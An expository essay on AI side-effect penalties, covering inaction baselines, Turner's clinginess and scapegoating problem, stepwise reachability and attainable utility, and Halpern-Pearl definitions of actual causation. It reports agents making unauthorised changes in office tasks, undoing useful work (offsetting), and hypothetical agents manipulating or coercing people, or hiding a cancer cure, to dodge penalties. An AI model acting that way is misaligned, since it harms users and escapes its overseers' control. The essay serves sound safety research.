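# Using actual causation and degrees of responsibility to attribute changes in the world to an AI agent

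## The problem of dividing up changes, and the causal models used for it

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an AI agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase. The reward function, which scores the agent's behaviour, usually covers the box but not the vase, because nobody can list in advance everything that should stay as it is. One remedy is an impact penalty, which designers subtract from the agent's reward in proportion to the side effects they attribute to the agent.

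Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write such a penalty in a general form. At each time step $t$ the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_t$ is the state of the environment and $a_t$ is the agent's action. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state has moved from the baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The penalty has to be finite because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. A large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, while the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase are too small a gain to do so.

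The result then depends on the baseline. If only the agent can change anything, the starting state works as a baseline, because every departure from it is the agent's doing. This stops being true when a person is also present. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there just as fast without touching the dish. With no penalty, it left the dish alone. When the researchers penalised departures from the starting state, it took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi is an irreversible change for which the agent would have been penalised. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports a similar result in an environment that generates some of its patterns at random. The penalty made the agent do more damage to those patterns,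 because destroying newly generated ones brought the environment closer to its starting state.

The usual fix is an inaction baseline, which is what would have happened had the agent done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. This handles changes that have nothing to do with the agent, but many changes in a shared environment are harder to attribute. People may respond to what the agent does, they and the agent may each contribute something, or each would have done the damage alone. *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, looks for a way to identify the effects for which a machine is responsible when it and a human both act. Penalizing an agent for other people's changes gives it a reason to stop them from changing things (clinginess), while never penalizing it for those changes gives it a reason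 to get people to do its damage (scapegoating).

Most work on impact penalties used toy environments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) described existing measures as limited to relatively simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the full state. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied a penalty of this kind to language-model agents, using a cautious default, such as doing nothing, as the baseline.

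Side effects have already been observed in AI agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made at least one change that the user had not authorised. The scoring did not have to determine who made each change, because only the agent acts in the simulated office and the scoring program counts the writes in the agent's own log.

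Attribution becomes harder when several parties act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines attribution as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. It treats this as record-keeping when there is only one agent, but with several, someone may have to reconstruct a chain of actions after the fact, and some outcomes have no single point of failure. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to a second agent. The second agent uses a third-party tool, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but not who started the chain. The paper calls the problem of tracing who actually caused such an outcome largely open. A better log would recover the chain, but a designer would still need some account of what would have happened otherwise to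 decide how much of the outcome to attribute to each link.

### Variables, equations and interventions

Structural causal models supply such an account. Judea Pearl developed the framework in the 1990s and later worked with Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, on definitions of causation that use it. Halpern (2018) builds these models from a few basic elements in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*.

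The modeller starts by choosing variables, each with a set of possible values. In a storeroom that holds a robot, a person and a vase, three will do for now:

- $R = 1$ if the robot acts carelessly, and $R = 0$ if it does not (standing still counts as 0).
- $P = 1$ if the person acts carelessly, and $P = 0$ if not.
- $B = 1$ if the vase breaks, and $B = 0$ if it survives.

Outside factors, such as a worn sensor or a bad night's sleep, determine whether the robot and the person are careless on a given day. The modeller takes these factors as given. Their values make up the context, which Halpern writes as $\vec{u}$. Here the context is a pair of numbers, and $(1,1)$ means that both are careless.

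Each remaining variable gets an equation that determines its value from the other variables and the outside factors. $R$ and $P$ take their values directly from the context. The modeller has to specify how $B$ depends on $R$ and $P$. The equals sign assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, as in a programming language. If $B = R$, then making the robot careless breaks the vase, but breaking the vase with a hammer does not make the robot careless. Halpern considers only models without loops, in which the modeller can order the variables so that none depends on a later one. In such a model the context determines the value of every variable, because one can solve the equations in that order.

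All the equations are deterministic. A real push only sometimes breaks a vase, but Halpern handles this by moving the chance into the outside factors, such as how the vase was standing, so that nothing is random once the context is fixed.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by overriding its equation. The modeller crosses out the equation for $R$, writes $R = 0$ in its place, leaves every other equation alone, and recomputes whatever depends on $R$. Halpern writes the altered model as $M_{R \leftarrow 0}$. A counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened, is then a calculation with a definite answer. To find out whether the vase would have survived had the robot been careful, keep the context of the actual day, set $R$ to 0, and look at $B$. The notation for "in model $M$ and context $\vec{u}$, the vase survives once $R$ is set to 0" is

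$$(M, \vec{u}) \models [R \leftarrow 0](B = 0).$$

Halpern argues that defining causes with a model that already has causal arrows in it is not circular, because the equations only record what interventions would do. Two people can agree on every equation and still disagree about which of the day's events caused the breakage. This seems right, and the storeroom example supports it. But the argument depends heavily on having the right equations. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that whether one event counts as a cause of another depends partly on the model.

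### Three ways to break a vase

Suppose the robot and the person were both careless and the vase is broken, so $R = 1$, $P = 1$ and $B = 1$. These facts fit at least three causal models that differ only in their equations.

In the joint version the vase sits in a heavy stand. One bump rocks it, and only two bumps together tip it over. The vase breaks if the robot and the person are both careless:

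$$B = \min(R, P).$$

In the overdetermined version there is no stand. The robot and the person bump the shelf at the same moment, and either bump would have been enough:

$$B = \max(R, P).$$

Overdetermination is the general name for cases in which two or more events each would have sufficed for the outcome.

In the preempted version either push would again have been enough, but the robot's arrives first. By the time the person's elbow swings through, the vase is already on the floor. Cases like this, in which one event brings about the outcome before a backup can, go by the name of preemption. The three variables cannot express the difference between this story and the overdetermined one, since in both of them the vase breaks exactly when at least one party is careless. So the model needs two more. Let $RH = 1$ if the robot's push hits the intact vase, and $PH = 1$ if the person's push does.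 Then

$$RH = R, \qquad PH = \min(P, 1 - RH), \qquad B = \max(RH, PH).$$

The middle equation encodes the timing, since the person's push hits an intact vase only if the person pushes and the robot's push has not already landed. On the day in question, $RH = 1$, $PH = 0$ and $B = 1$.

The joint and overdetermined versions copy a forest fire example that Halpern uses, in which wet wood needs both lightning and an arsonist's match to burn, while dry wood needs only one of them. The preempted version copies a story from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) models this story with the same pair of extra variables for whose rock hits.

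### What the but-for test charges

The oldest test for a cause, the but-for test, asks whether the outcome would have happened without it. Halpern traces the idea to Hume and describes the test as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, where courts decide who must pay for an injury. In a given causal model and context, $X = x$ is a but-for cause of an outcome if both actually happened and setting $X$ to some other value $x'$ would have prevented the outcome.

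In the joint version, setting $R$ to 0 gives $B = \min(0, 1) = 0$, so the vase survives and the robot's carelessness was a but-for cause. In the overdetermined version, the same intervention gives $B = \max(0, 1) = 1$, and the vase breaks anyway. In the preempted version, setting $R$ to 0 makes $RH = 0$, so nothing stops the person's push from landing. Then $PH = 1$, and again $B = 1$.

| Version | Does the vase break if only the robot is careful? | Does it break if only the person is careful? | But-for causes |
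|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | No | No | Robot and person |
| Overdetermined | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Preempted | Yes | Yes | Neither |

This is an odd way to divide up changes. The vase breaks in all three versions, but each party is held responsible for the whole breakage in the joint version, and neither is held responsible in the other two. In the preempted version, it seems fine not to hold the person responsible, since the person's elbow hit nothing. It is much harder to accept that the robot isn't responsible, because its push broke the vase. The overdetermined version is less clear-cut. Halpern counts both the lightning and the match as causes of the fire when either would have been enough, and most people would probably say the same of the two bumps. But intervening on one party alone can't show this, because the vase survives only if both $R$ and $P$ are set to 0.

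How much of the loss the test attributes to the robot also depends on how the person behaves. In the overdetermined version with context $(1,0)$, the robot is careless and the person is not. Setting $R$ to 0 now saves the vase, so the test attributes the whole loss to the robot. The robot acted the same way in the earlier context, but the test attributed none of the loss to it because the person was careless too.

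Whether to accept the but-for verdicts depends on what the penalty is for. If it is meant to discourage the robot from making a difference, it should not apply when the vase would have broken whatever the robot did. That position is coherent, but it conflicts with the ordinary judgement that the robot is still responsible for the breakage if it was the robot that broke the vase.

### One occasion and many

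The storeroom question concerns one vase on one day, so it is about what philosophers call actual causation. Type causation concerns general claims. Halpern's 2015 paper gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as an example of type causation, and the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused him to get cancer last year as an example of actual causation. Here, an actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, as judged by a stated formal definition.

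The two kinds of question can have opposite answers. Suppose the person is careless on one visit in ten, whatever the robot does. In the overdetermined version, the vase always breaks if the robot is careless, and breaks one time in ten if the robot is careful, so the robot's carelessness raises the chance of breakage by 0.9. In the joint version, it raises the chance from 0 to 0.1. The average effect of the robot's carelessness is therefore nine times as large in the overdetermined version. But on a day when both are careless, the but-for test counts the robot's carelessness as a cause only in the joint version, which is the reverse of what the averages suggest.

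Both numbers are useful. A designer choosing between two robots for a room full of vases would want the average. Krakovna and colleagues' impact penalty, however, penalizes the agent at a particular time step for the state of the environment at that step, and the agent learns from how these penalties add up. Whoever sets the penalty must therefore decide how much to penalize this agent for this particular change.

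Causation also differs from responsibility and blame, which have technical meanings here. Causation is all or nothing. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, every voter for the winner is a cause of an 11–0 victory, and so is each of the six majority voters in a 6–5 victory. The degree of responsibility, which Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced in 2004, is a number from 0 to 1 that distinguishes these cases. A voter's degree of responsibility is lower when more has to change before the outcome depends on that voter's vote. The number is not a moral judgment, so a bolt of lightning can have a positive degree of responsibility for a fire.

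Degree of blame depends on what the agent knew. It is the degree of responsibility the agent would expect to have, averaged over the situations it thinks possible. In Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. Only one of them has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman is the only cause of the death and has degree of responsibility 1, and the other nine have 0. Each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. This averages over one agent's uncertainty about a single event, whereas the storeroom arithmetic averaged over many visits.

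A designer can therefore penalize the robot for the broken vase in one of four ways. The first is to penalize any difference between what happened and what would have happened had the robot done nothing. In the storeroom, this gives the same answers as the but-for test, because being careful and doing nothing are the same value of $R$. The second is to penalize the robot for what it actually caused, using Halpern and Pearl's definitions, under which the modeller can hold other variables fixed while testing for dependence. This suits a designer who thinks the robot should be penalized for the vase it pushed over. A designer who also thinks that one careless party among many should be penalized less than one acting alone can use the third way, which is to penalize by degree of responsibility. The fourth is to penalize by degree of blame, which may be appropriate if the robot had no way of knowing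 that the vase was there.

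## Charging the agent for any difference from inaction

A designer who charges the robot for any difference it makes doesn't need a theory of causation. The designer simulates the storeroom twice, once with the robot acting and once with it standing still, and charges the robot for whatever breaks only in the first run. This requires a good simulator and a clear definition of "standing still", but no list of candidate causes or rule about which other events to hold fixed while testing each one.

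The charge also suits the purpose of a penalty, which is to change what the robot does. If the vase will break whatever the robot does, charging the robot won't save it and may make the robot take a slower route for no benefit. Usually the robot can't tell in advance whether it is in such a case. Suppose the person is careless on one visit in ten. A careless robot is then charged for a vase on nine visits in ten in the overdetermined version and on one in ten in the joint version. In both versions, the average charge equals the average harm the robot does, so a robot that learns over many visits gets the right incentive, even if the charge on a particular visit looks odd. This is probably the best argument for the view, and anyone who prefers a richer notion of cause has to explain what it would improve.

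The arithmetic relies on the assumption that the person is careless equally often whatever the robot does. Most problems arise when people change their behavior in response to the robot.

### Comparing runs when people respond

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, worked on this problem in his 2018 post on clinginess. He describes the world as a stochastic game, in which players choose actions at each time step and the state of the world changes depending on those actions and possibly on chance. The two players are a machine $M$ and a human $H$, who can stand in for everyone else. Each sees what the other did on earlier steps and can always choose to do nothing. A policy $\pi$ is a player's rule for choosing actions. Under the policy $\pi_M^{:t}$, the machine follows its plan for $t$ steps and then does nothing, so under $\pi_M^{:0}$ it does nothing from the start.

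The function $\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ returns the set of side effects, immediate and delayed, that would follow if the two players used those policies. To make this function well defined, Turner assumes that the machine predicts people and physics perfectly, can identify every relevant agent, and has a sensible way to divide the world into objects whose changes count as effects. He made these strong assumptions because he wanted to know whether the idea works in principle before asking whether anyone could build it.

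In the simplest scheme each player acts once, and the machine pays for

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M^{:0}).$$

The minus sign removes from the first set everything that is also in the second. If the machine presses a button that destroys a city, the destruction is only in the first set, so the machine is charged for it. Nobody has time to respond, so the difference contains only what the machine did.

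Over several steps the same formula goes wrong. Suppose the machine sweeps the storeroom and the person, pleased with the clean floor, decides to rearrange the shelves. In the run where the machine does nothing, the floor stays dirty and the person leaves the shelves alone. The machine therefore pays for the person's decision. Turner's second scheme changes the comparison run, so that the person acts as if they had seen the machine carry out its plan, while the machine in fact does nothing:

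$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H \mid \pi_M,\ \pi_M^{:0}).$$

Now the person rearranges the shelves in both runs, so the change cancels out. This works only in what Turner calls a stationary environment, where earlier actions never affect which later actions are possible or what effects those later actions have.

In Turner's example, the machine pushes a vase to the left, which makes it possible for a person to break it, and the person then decides to do so. In the comparison run, where the machine does nothing, the person tries to break the unmoved vase and fails. The machine is therefore penalized for the broken vase, even though the person chose to break it.

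His third scheme compares runs one step at a time. At each step $t$, the machine simulates both following its plan through step $t$ before stopping and stopping one step sooner. At the step when the person breaks the vase, the push has already happened in both simulations, so the breakage occurs in both and cancels out.

Turner's first version of this scheme penalized the machine for harms that never happened. If the machine pushes a vase off a table and then catches it, a simulation in which it stops acting after the push ends with a smashed vase. He therefore changed the scheme to penalize an effect only if it appears in exactly one of the two simulations and also occurs at the same time step when the machine carries out the whole plan. This removes the penalty for the caught vase. Turner notes that the two simpler schemes are special cases of this one.

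The number of simulations grows in proportion to the number of time steps and doesn't depend on how many people $H$ stands for, which is an advantage over any method that has to test each party separately. But each run gets harder as $H$ includes more people, because the simulator must predict all of them. Turner assumes the simulator can do this.

It isn't obvious that an agent should avoid a penalty for pushing a vase that it then catches. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) sides with Turner in saying it should, against a later penalty that Turner himself built with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. The later penalty simulates the agent's current action followed by inaction, so it leaves out anything the agent would do next, such as controlling its landing after a jump. The paper recommends simulating something else after the action,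 such as the agent's current policy. However, Turner's list of requirements for impact measures, written soon after the clinginess post, included penalizing plans that would do great harm if someone switched the machine off halfway, such as juggling bombs. He no longer endorses grading measures by that list, but the worry seems sound. A designer who expects to use the off switch has a reason to penalize the push even if the agent would catch the vase.

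### The vase on the conveyor belt

A commenter on Turner's post found a flaw in the step-by-step comparison. Suppose the robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end and breaks a few steps later. The vase is intact when the robot puts it down, and by the time it breaks, it is already on the belt in both simulations. If each comparison covers only the current step, the robot is never penalized. Turner agreed that the post as written had this flaw, but said he had meant both simulations to keep running after the robot stops. The vase would then break only in the simulation where the robot put it on the belt.

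Krakovna and colleagues use the same example and make the same kind of repair. Their stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action. From that state and from the actual one, they simulate the agent doing nothing from then on, which they call an inaction rollout, and compare the two futures. If $V$ measures something worth preserving, the value of a rollout is

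$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big),$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state $k$ steps into the rollout and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Let $V$ be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it has broken, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. In the baseline rollout the vase lasts forever, so $RV = 1$. If the vase on the belt breaks two steps later, its rollout is worth $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$. The robot pays the difference, 0.81 of a vase.

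The formula includes the delayed breakage, but the charge shrinks as the delay grows. The charge for a vase that breaks after $k$ steps is $0.9^k$, so after fifty steps it is about half a percent of the full charge. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this problem but makes the charge depend on a longer stretch of simulated future.

The commenter's second worry was that a machine could route its influence through chains of events too tangled for anyone to model, and so avoid any penalty for the results. Longer simulations don't remove this worry. Turner conceded that modelling such chains is a lot to ask, and said he was looking for a solution without regard to practical limits. That's reasonable for a theoretical post, but the main advantage of this approach is that it needs little beyond a simulator, so any weakness in the simulator weakens the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues gave their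 agents a perfect model of the environment to compute what inaction would lead to, and they say their exact measure isn't tractable beyond gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds laid out in squares.

### Clingy or manipulative

Running the simulations forward also means that the robot is again penalized for people's choices. Suppose the robot pushes the vase to the left, and the simulation predicts that the person will then break it. The vase breaks only in the run with the push, so the robot is penalized for the person's choice. To avoid this, the designer has to leave the person's later choices out of the simulated future.

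Turner claims that neither option is safe. If the machine is penalized for what people do in response to it, it has a reason to control what they do. One commenter imagined a machine that develops a cure for cancer and keeps it secret, because publishing it would lead people to cure one another, which wouldn't have happened if the machine had done nothing. Turner agreed that this could happen, and expected less benign failures to be more likely. If the machine isn't penalized for people's responses, it can get people to do damage on its behalf. It could threaten them with something terrible or, if it can act on them physically, coerce them more directly. Turner says that exempting people's actions amounts to assuming that people are incorruptible.

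A designer would like to penalize an agent for forcing a person at gunpoint to break a vase, but not when the person happens to see the agent and breaks a vase for their own reasons. Turner couldn't find a way to draw this line without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. He sees an impact penalty as a safeguard in case the attempt to teach an agent human values fails, and a penalty that relies on the agent's grasp of acceptable influence could fail for the same reason. His forest fire example shows that the line is gradual, since someone might light the fire, persuade another person to light it, incite them by accident, or start a long chain of events that ends with them lighting it. Turner doubts that responsibility differs much between these cases if the agent foresaw everything.

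A commenter questioned the clingy half of the trade-off, arguing that freezing people in place is itself an enormous change from inaction. The penalty would therefore weigh heavily against it, and the machine might learn to avoid undue influence on people instead. Turner replied that he didn't see how to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset, where the agent undoes its own useful work to return the world to the baseline. The commenter seems right about crude measures such as locking everyone in. The secret cancer cure is harder to dismiss, because secrecy brings the world closer to the inaction run, so no penalty for departing from that run will discourage it.

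Krakovna and colleagues observed offsetting in an experiment where an agent earned a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the belt carried it to destruction. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, in which the agent does nothing from the start, the vase breaks. An agent that saved the vase was therefore penalized for the difference at every later step. With several ways of measuring that difference, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent with no penalty left the vase safe nearly every time. The stepwise baseline prevented offsetting for every measure tested, because it penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it. Two measures also avoided offsetting under the ordinary baseline, since they penalized only irreversible losses and taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

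The commenter suggested that the choice of baseline therefore involves a different trade-off from the one Turner described. Comparing with inaction from the start counts people's reactions, which discourages manipulation but encourages offsetting. Comparing step by step, with people's reactions exempt, does the reverse. Some combination might avoid both problems, but the commenter didn't propose one. The gridworld results can't settle how people's reactions affect this trade-off, because the only person in those environments, the sushi customer, never reacts to the agent.

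### When the vase would have broken anyway

The storeroom case is a problem even without any reactions. In the overdetermined version, the vase breaks in both runs, so the robot receives no penalty, just as under the but-for test.

In the preempted version, the penalty depends on how finely the designer describes the effects. If the simulator records only whether the vase is broken at the end of the day, the robot again receives no penalty. Turner's filter is stricter because it matches effects by time step. If the person's elbow would have arrived one step after the robot's push, the breakage at the earlier step happens only if the robot acts, so the robot is penalized for a whole vase. Turner counts this as a strength. If an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, a machine can't escape the penalty for its own destruction unless it destroys the same objects in the same way and at the same time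 as the asteroid would. Under the rollout formula with $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot is penalized for a tenth of a vase, because standing still would have preserved the vase for one more step, which is worth 0.1.

Each of these three charges for the same push has some merit. The tenth is the most faithful to the idea of charging for differences, since without the push the vase would have stayed intact for only one more step. Turner's full charge fits the ordinary judgement that the robot broke the vase, but only because of the timing. A robot that grabs at a falling vase and delays the crash by one step would also be charged in full, and the full charge disappears in the overdetermined version, where both bumps happen at the same time.

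Despite the argument from averages, the zero penalty matters if carelessness is common. Suppose the person is replaced by a second robot with the same penalty, and moving carefully takes slightly longer. In the overdetermined version, neither robot is penalized if both are careless. The penalty then gives neither a reason to become careful alone, because the other would still break the vase and the careful robot would only lose time. If both are already careful, the penalty can keep them that way, since a robot that turned careless would be penalized for the whole vase.

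The charges don't add up to the loss either. In the joint version each robot is charged for a whole vase, so together they are charged for two, and in the overdetermined version they are charged for none. This matters if a designer wants to divide one loss among several parties, but it is harmless if the charge is only a signal to each robot separately. Turner guessed that a better answer to his own problem might use some equivalent of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a total among contributors. He also suggested varying what each party knows in the counterfactual at each step, but he didn't develop either idea.

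Sometimes doing nothing would lead to disaster. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. If it stopped acting at any moment, the car would crash, which would spill the coffee anyway, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car. Comparing with inaction from the start would catch the spill, since the car would never have left the garage, but it would bring back the problem of offsetting. The researchers suggest a better default, such as following the road, but acknowledge that it is hard to define one without knowing the task. Overman and Bayati's cautious default also allows for such cases, because it need not be inaction.

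### Whether changes to the world are the right thing to measure

Turner later came to think that he had been measuring the wrong thing. If any list of "effects on the world" leads to a choice between clinginess and scapegoating, perhaps impact isn't about the state of the world. He argues that people care about how well they can get what they want, which he calls attainable utility. In his example, rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be a huge physical change but would matter to no one. A $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to someone who had no idea what money or anything else was made of. On this view, vases matter because of what they allow people to have or do.

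The penalty he built on this idea charges the machine for changing its own ability to achieve a range of goals, as a stand-in for people's ability to achieve theirs. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation, the distance between the actual state $s_t$ and the baseline $s'_t$ is

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big| V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t) \big|.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of reward functions, which may have nothing to do with the task, and $V_r(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect under $r$ starting from $s$. The penalty counts gains in attainable reward as well as losses, so an agent that seizes resources is penalized for its new power. Turner also proved that an agent can't change how well it could achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, without changing how well it could achieve some other goal. Every useful action therefore incurs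 some penalty if $\mathcal{R}$ is broad enough.

Turner argues that a machine can only scapegoat if the penalty has a step that assigns effects to the person or the machine, and this approach has no such step. It is less clear that the approach avoids clinginess. In a later exchange, Turner worried that a machine might constrain people's reactions in advance to limit how much they change what it can achieve. The other participant thought some of this was desirable, because a machine that is penalized for people's predictable reactions also has less reason to act through people. The machine's abilities also differ from people's, so a robot could take away something a person needs while leaving its own options almost unchanged. How often that happens depends on the goals in $\mathcal{R}$.

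The experiments suggest that the agent's behaviour still depends heavily on the baseline. Under this measure too, Krakovna and colleagues' agent took the customer's sushi when the baseline was the starting state, and it left the sushi alone with either inaction baseline. When the baseline was inaction from the start, the agent also put the rescued vase back on the belt. A variant that penalised only losses sometimes avoided this, which the researchers thought was probably because its learning hadn't converged. Turner has since added a caution to his writing on attainable utility. That writing treats reward as specifying what a machine wants, which he now considers a mistake about how training works. These arguments about incentives describe the behaviour that scores best under the penalty, and a trained system may not behave that way.

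Attainable utility doesn't help with the overdetermined vase. If the room ends up in the same state whether or not the robot bumps the shelf, then $V_r$ is the same in both runs for every goal in the set, and the penalty is zero. Any other measure of distance between the actual state and that baseline is also zero, so a designer who thinks the robot should be penalized for this vase has to change which runs the penalty compares.

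## Charging the agent for what it actually caused

One way to change the runs is to hold more of the actual day fixed. In the preempted version, the inaction run removes the robot's push and lets everything else follow, so the person's elbow hits the vase, which is still standing. If the designer also holds fixed the fact that the elbow hit nothing on the actual day, the vase survives. The comparison then implies that the robot broke the vase, as most people would say without any theory.

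Making the penalty follow actual causes turns this move into a general rule. Its main appeal is that people already settle disputes this way. Halpern points out that a lawyer trying to show which of two gunmen killed the victim will present evidence of what happened, such as the side on which the bullet entered. It is no defence that the other gunman would have killed the victim a moment later. In the same way, the penalty for a broken vase would depend on whose push hit it, not on who was about to break it. This penalty needs only a record of who hit what, whereas penalties based on differences ranged from nothing to a whole vase for the same preempted push, depending on how the designer treated time.

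### Halpern's 2015 definition

Halpern and Pearl published their definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern revised it again in 2015, and this modified definition is the simplest of the three. Write $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ for the candidate cause, which may be one event or several together, and $\varphi$ for the outcome. The candidate is an actual cause of the outcome in model $M$ and context $\vec{u}$ if it meets three conditions:

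- **AC1.** The candidate and the outcome both happened: $(M, \vec{u}) \models (\vec{X} = \vec{x}) \wedge \varphi$.
- **AC2.** The outcome would not have occurred if the candidate had taken some alternative setting $\vec{x}'$ while a (possibly empty) set of other variables $\vec{W}$ stayed at their actual values $\vec{w}$. In symbols, $(M, \vec{u}) \models [\vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w},\ \vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}']\,\neg\varphi$.
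- **AC3.** No smaller set of the events in $\vec{X}$ meets the first two conditions.

AC2, the main condition, is the but-for test with one added freedom. When changing the candidate cause, the modeller may freeze other variables, but only at their actual values. The set of frozen variables is called the contingency. Nothing has to be frozen, so any single event that passes the but-for test is also an actual cause. AC3 requires that a cause have no unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

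In the joint version of the storeroom example, each party's carelessness was a but-for cause, so each is an actual cause without our having to hold any other variable at its actual value. The two together are not a further cause, because each already qualifies alone.

In the overdetermined version, $B = \max(R, P)$. Neither party's carelessness passes the but-for test. Holding the other party's variable fixed doesn't change this, because its actual value is 1, which is enough to break the vase. Setting both $R$ and $P$ to 0 saves the vase, so the conjunction $R = 1 \wedge P = 1$ is an actual cause. Halpern calls each conjunct part of a cause.

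The preempted version uses the two extra variables, $RH$ and $PH$, to represent whether the robot's or the person's push hits the vase, with $PH = \min(P, 1 - RH)$ and $B = \max(RH, PH)$. In the actual events, $RH = 1$ and $PH = 0$. If we hold $PH$ at 0 and set $R$ to 0, then $RH = 0$ and $B = \max(0, 0) = 0$, so the robot's carelessness is a cause. If we set $P$ to 0 instead, the robot's push still hits the vase and breaks it, whichever variables we hold at their actual values, so $P$ is not a cause by itself. It isn't part of a larger cause either, because any set that contains both $R$ and $P$ is larger than it needs to be.

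| Version | But-for causes | Actual causes (2015 definition) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Robot and person, each alone | Robot and person, each alone |
| Overdetermined | Neither | The pair; each party is part of a cause |
| Preempted | Neither | Robot alone |

The 2015 definition gives the same result as the but-for test for the joint vase and corrects the test's result for the preempted one. For the overdetermined vase, the result depends on whether the designer penalizes parts of causes. If the penalty covers only events that are causes on their own, neither party is penalized, as under the but-for test. Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under this definition, which is a reason to penalize parts too. If the designer does so, the robot receives the full penalty for a vase in all three versions, unless the designer scales the penalty.

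Charging for parts also helps with two careless robots. Under a penalty on differences, neither had a reason to become careful alone. If parts count, each robot is charged for the vase, and one that becomes careful alone is charged nothing. But the average charge no longer equals the average harm. Suppose a person is careless on nine visits in ten, whatever the robot does. In the overdetermined version, a careless robot is charged for a vase on every visit but makes a difference on only one in ten. It will learn to take slower routes around vases that were mostly going to break anyway. A designer who cares only about saving vases should probably prefer the penalty on differences here. Charging for actual causes makes more sense when there are several agents in the room and each could otherwise escape the charge because of the others.

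### The 2001 and 2005 versions

The earlier versions gave the modeller more freedom. The 2001 version let a contingency set other variables to values they never had. The modeller can then suppose that the person was careful, and under that supposition the overdetermined breakage depends on the robot. The same reasoning applies to the person, so each party's carelessness is a cause by itself, not just part of one.

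This freedom needs a limit, because in the preempted version the modeller could suppose that the robot had been careful, and the breakage would then depend on the person, who hit nothing. Halpern and Pearl added a sufficiency condition to prevent this. The modeller divides the variables into $\vec{W}$, which the contingency sets, and $\vec{Z}$, which contains the candidate cause and all the other variables. The outcome must still occur when the candidate has its actual value and $\vec{W}$ has its supposed values, no matter which variables in $\vec{Z}$ the modeller resets to their actual values. For the person's push, $\vec{W}$ contains $R$, which is set to 0. $PH$ was actually 0, and resetting it to 0 leaves the vase intact, so the person's push isn't a cause.

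Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to this version in 2003. In their example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A does load B's gun, but B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots his. A's loading shouldn't count as a cause of the death, but under the 2001 definition it does, because the modeller can suppose that B shot and C didn't. The 2005 version requires the outcome to occur even if the modeller makes only some of these changes. If the modeller changes only C's action, neither B nor C shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

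More counterexamples followed. Weslake described a lamp with three switches that can each be set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches match. One switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The switch at 1 matches neither of the others, but under the 2005 definition it is a cause of the light, because the modeller can suppose that one of the others had been at 1. Livengood described a candidate who wins an election by 17 votes to 2. The two losing votes aren't causes of the victory, but under the definition they become causes if a third candidate joins the ballot and receives no votes. The modeller can then suppose that eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, in which case one losing voter could have produced a tie by doing the same.

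In each of these cases, the contingency describes votes, shots or switch positions that never occurred. Halpern's 2015 revision allows the modeller only to freeze variables at their actual values, which makes the sufficiency condition hold automatically. The revision gives the expected answer for the loaded gun, the lamp and the losing voters. Halpern proves that it is also stricter, in that any event that is even part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier ones. It sometimes excludes events that seem to be causes, unless the modeller adds variables for how the outcome came about.

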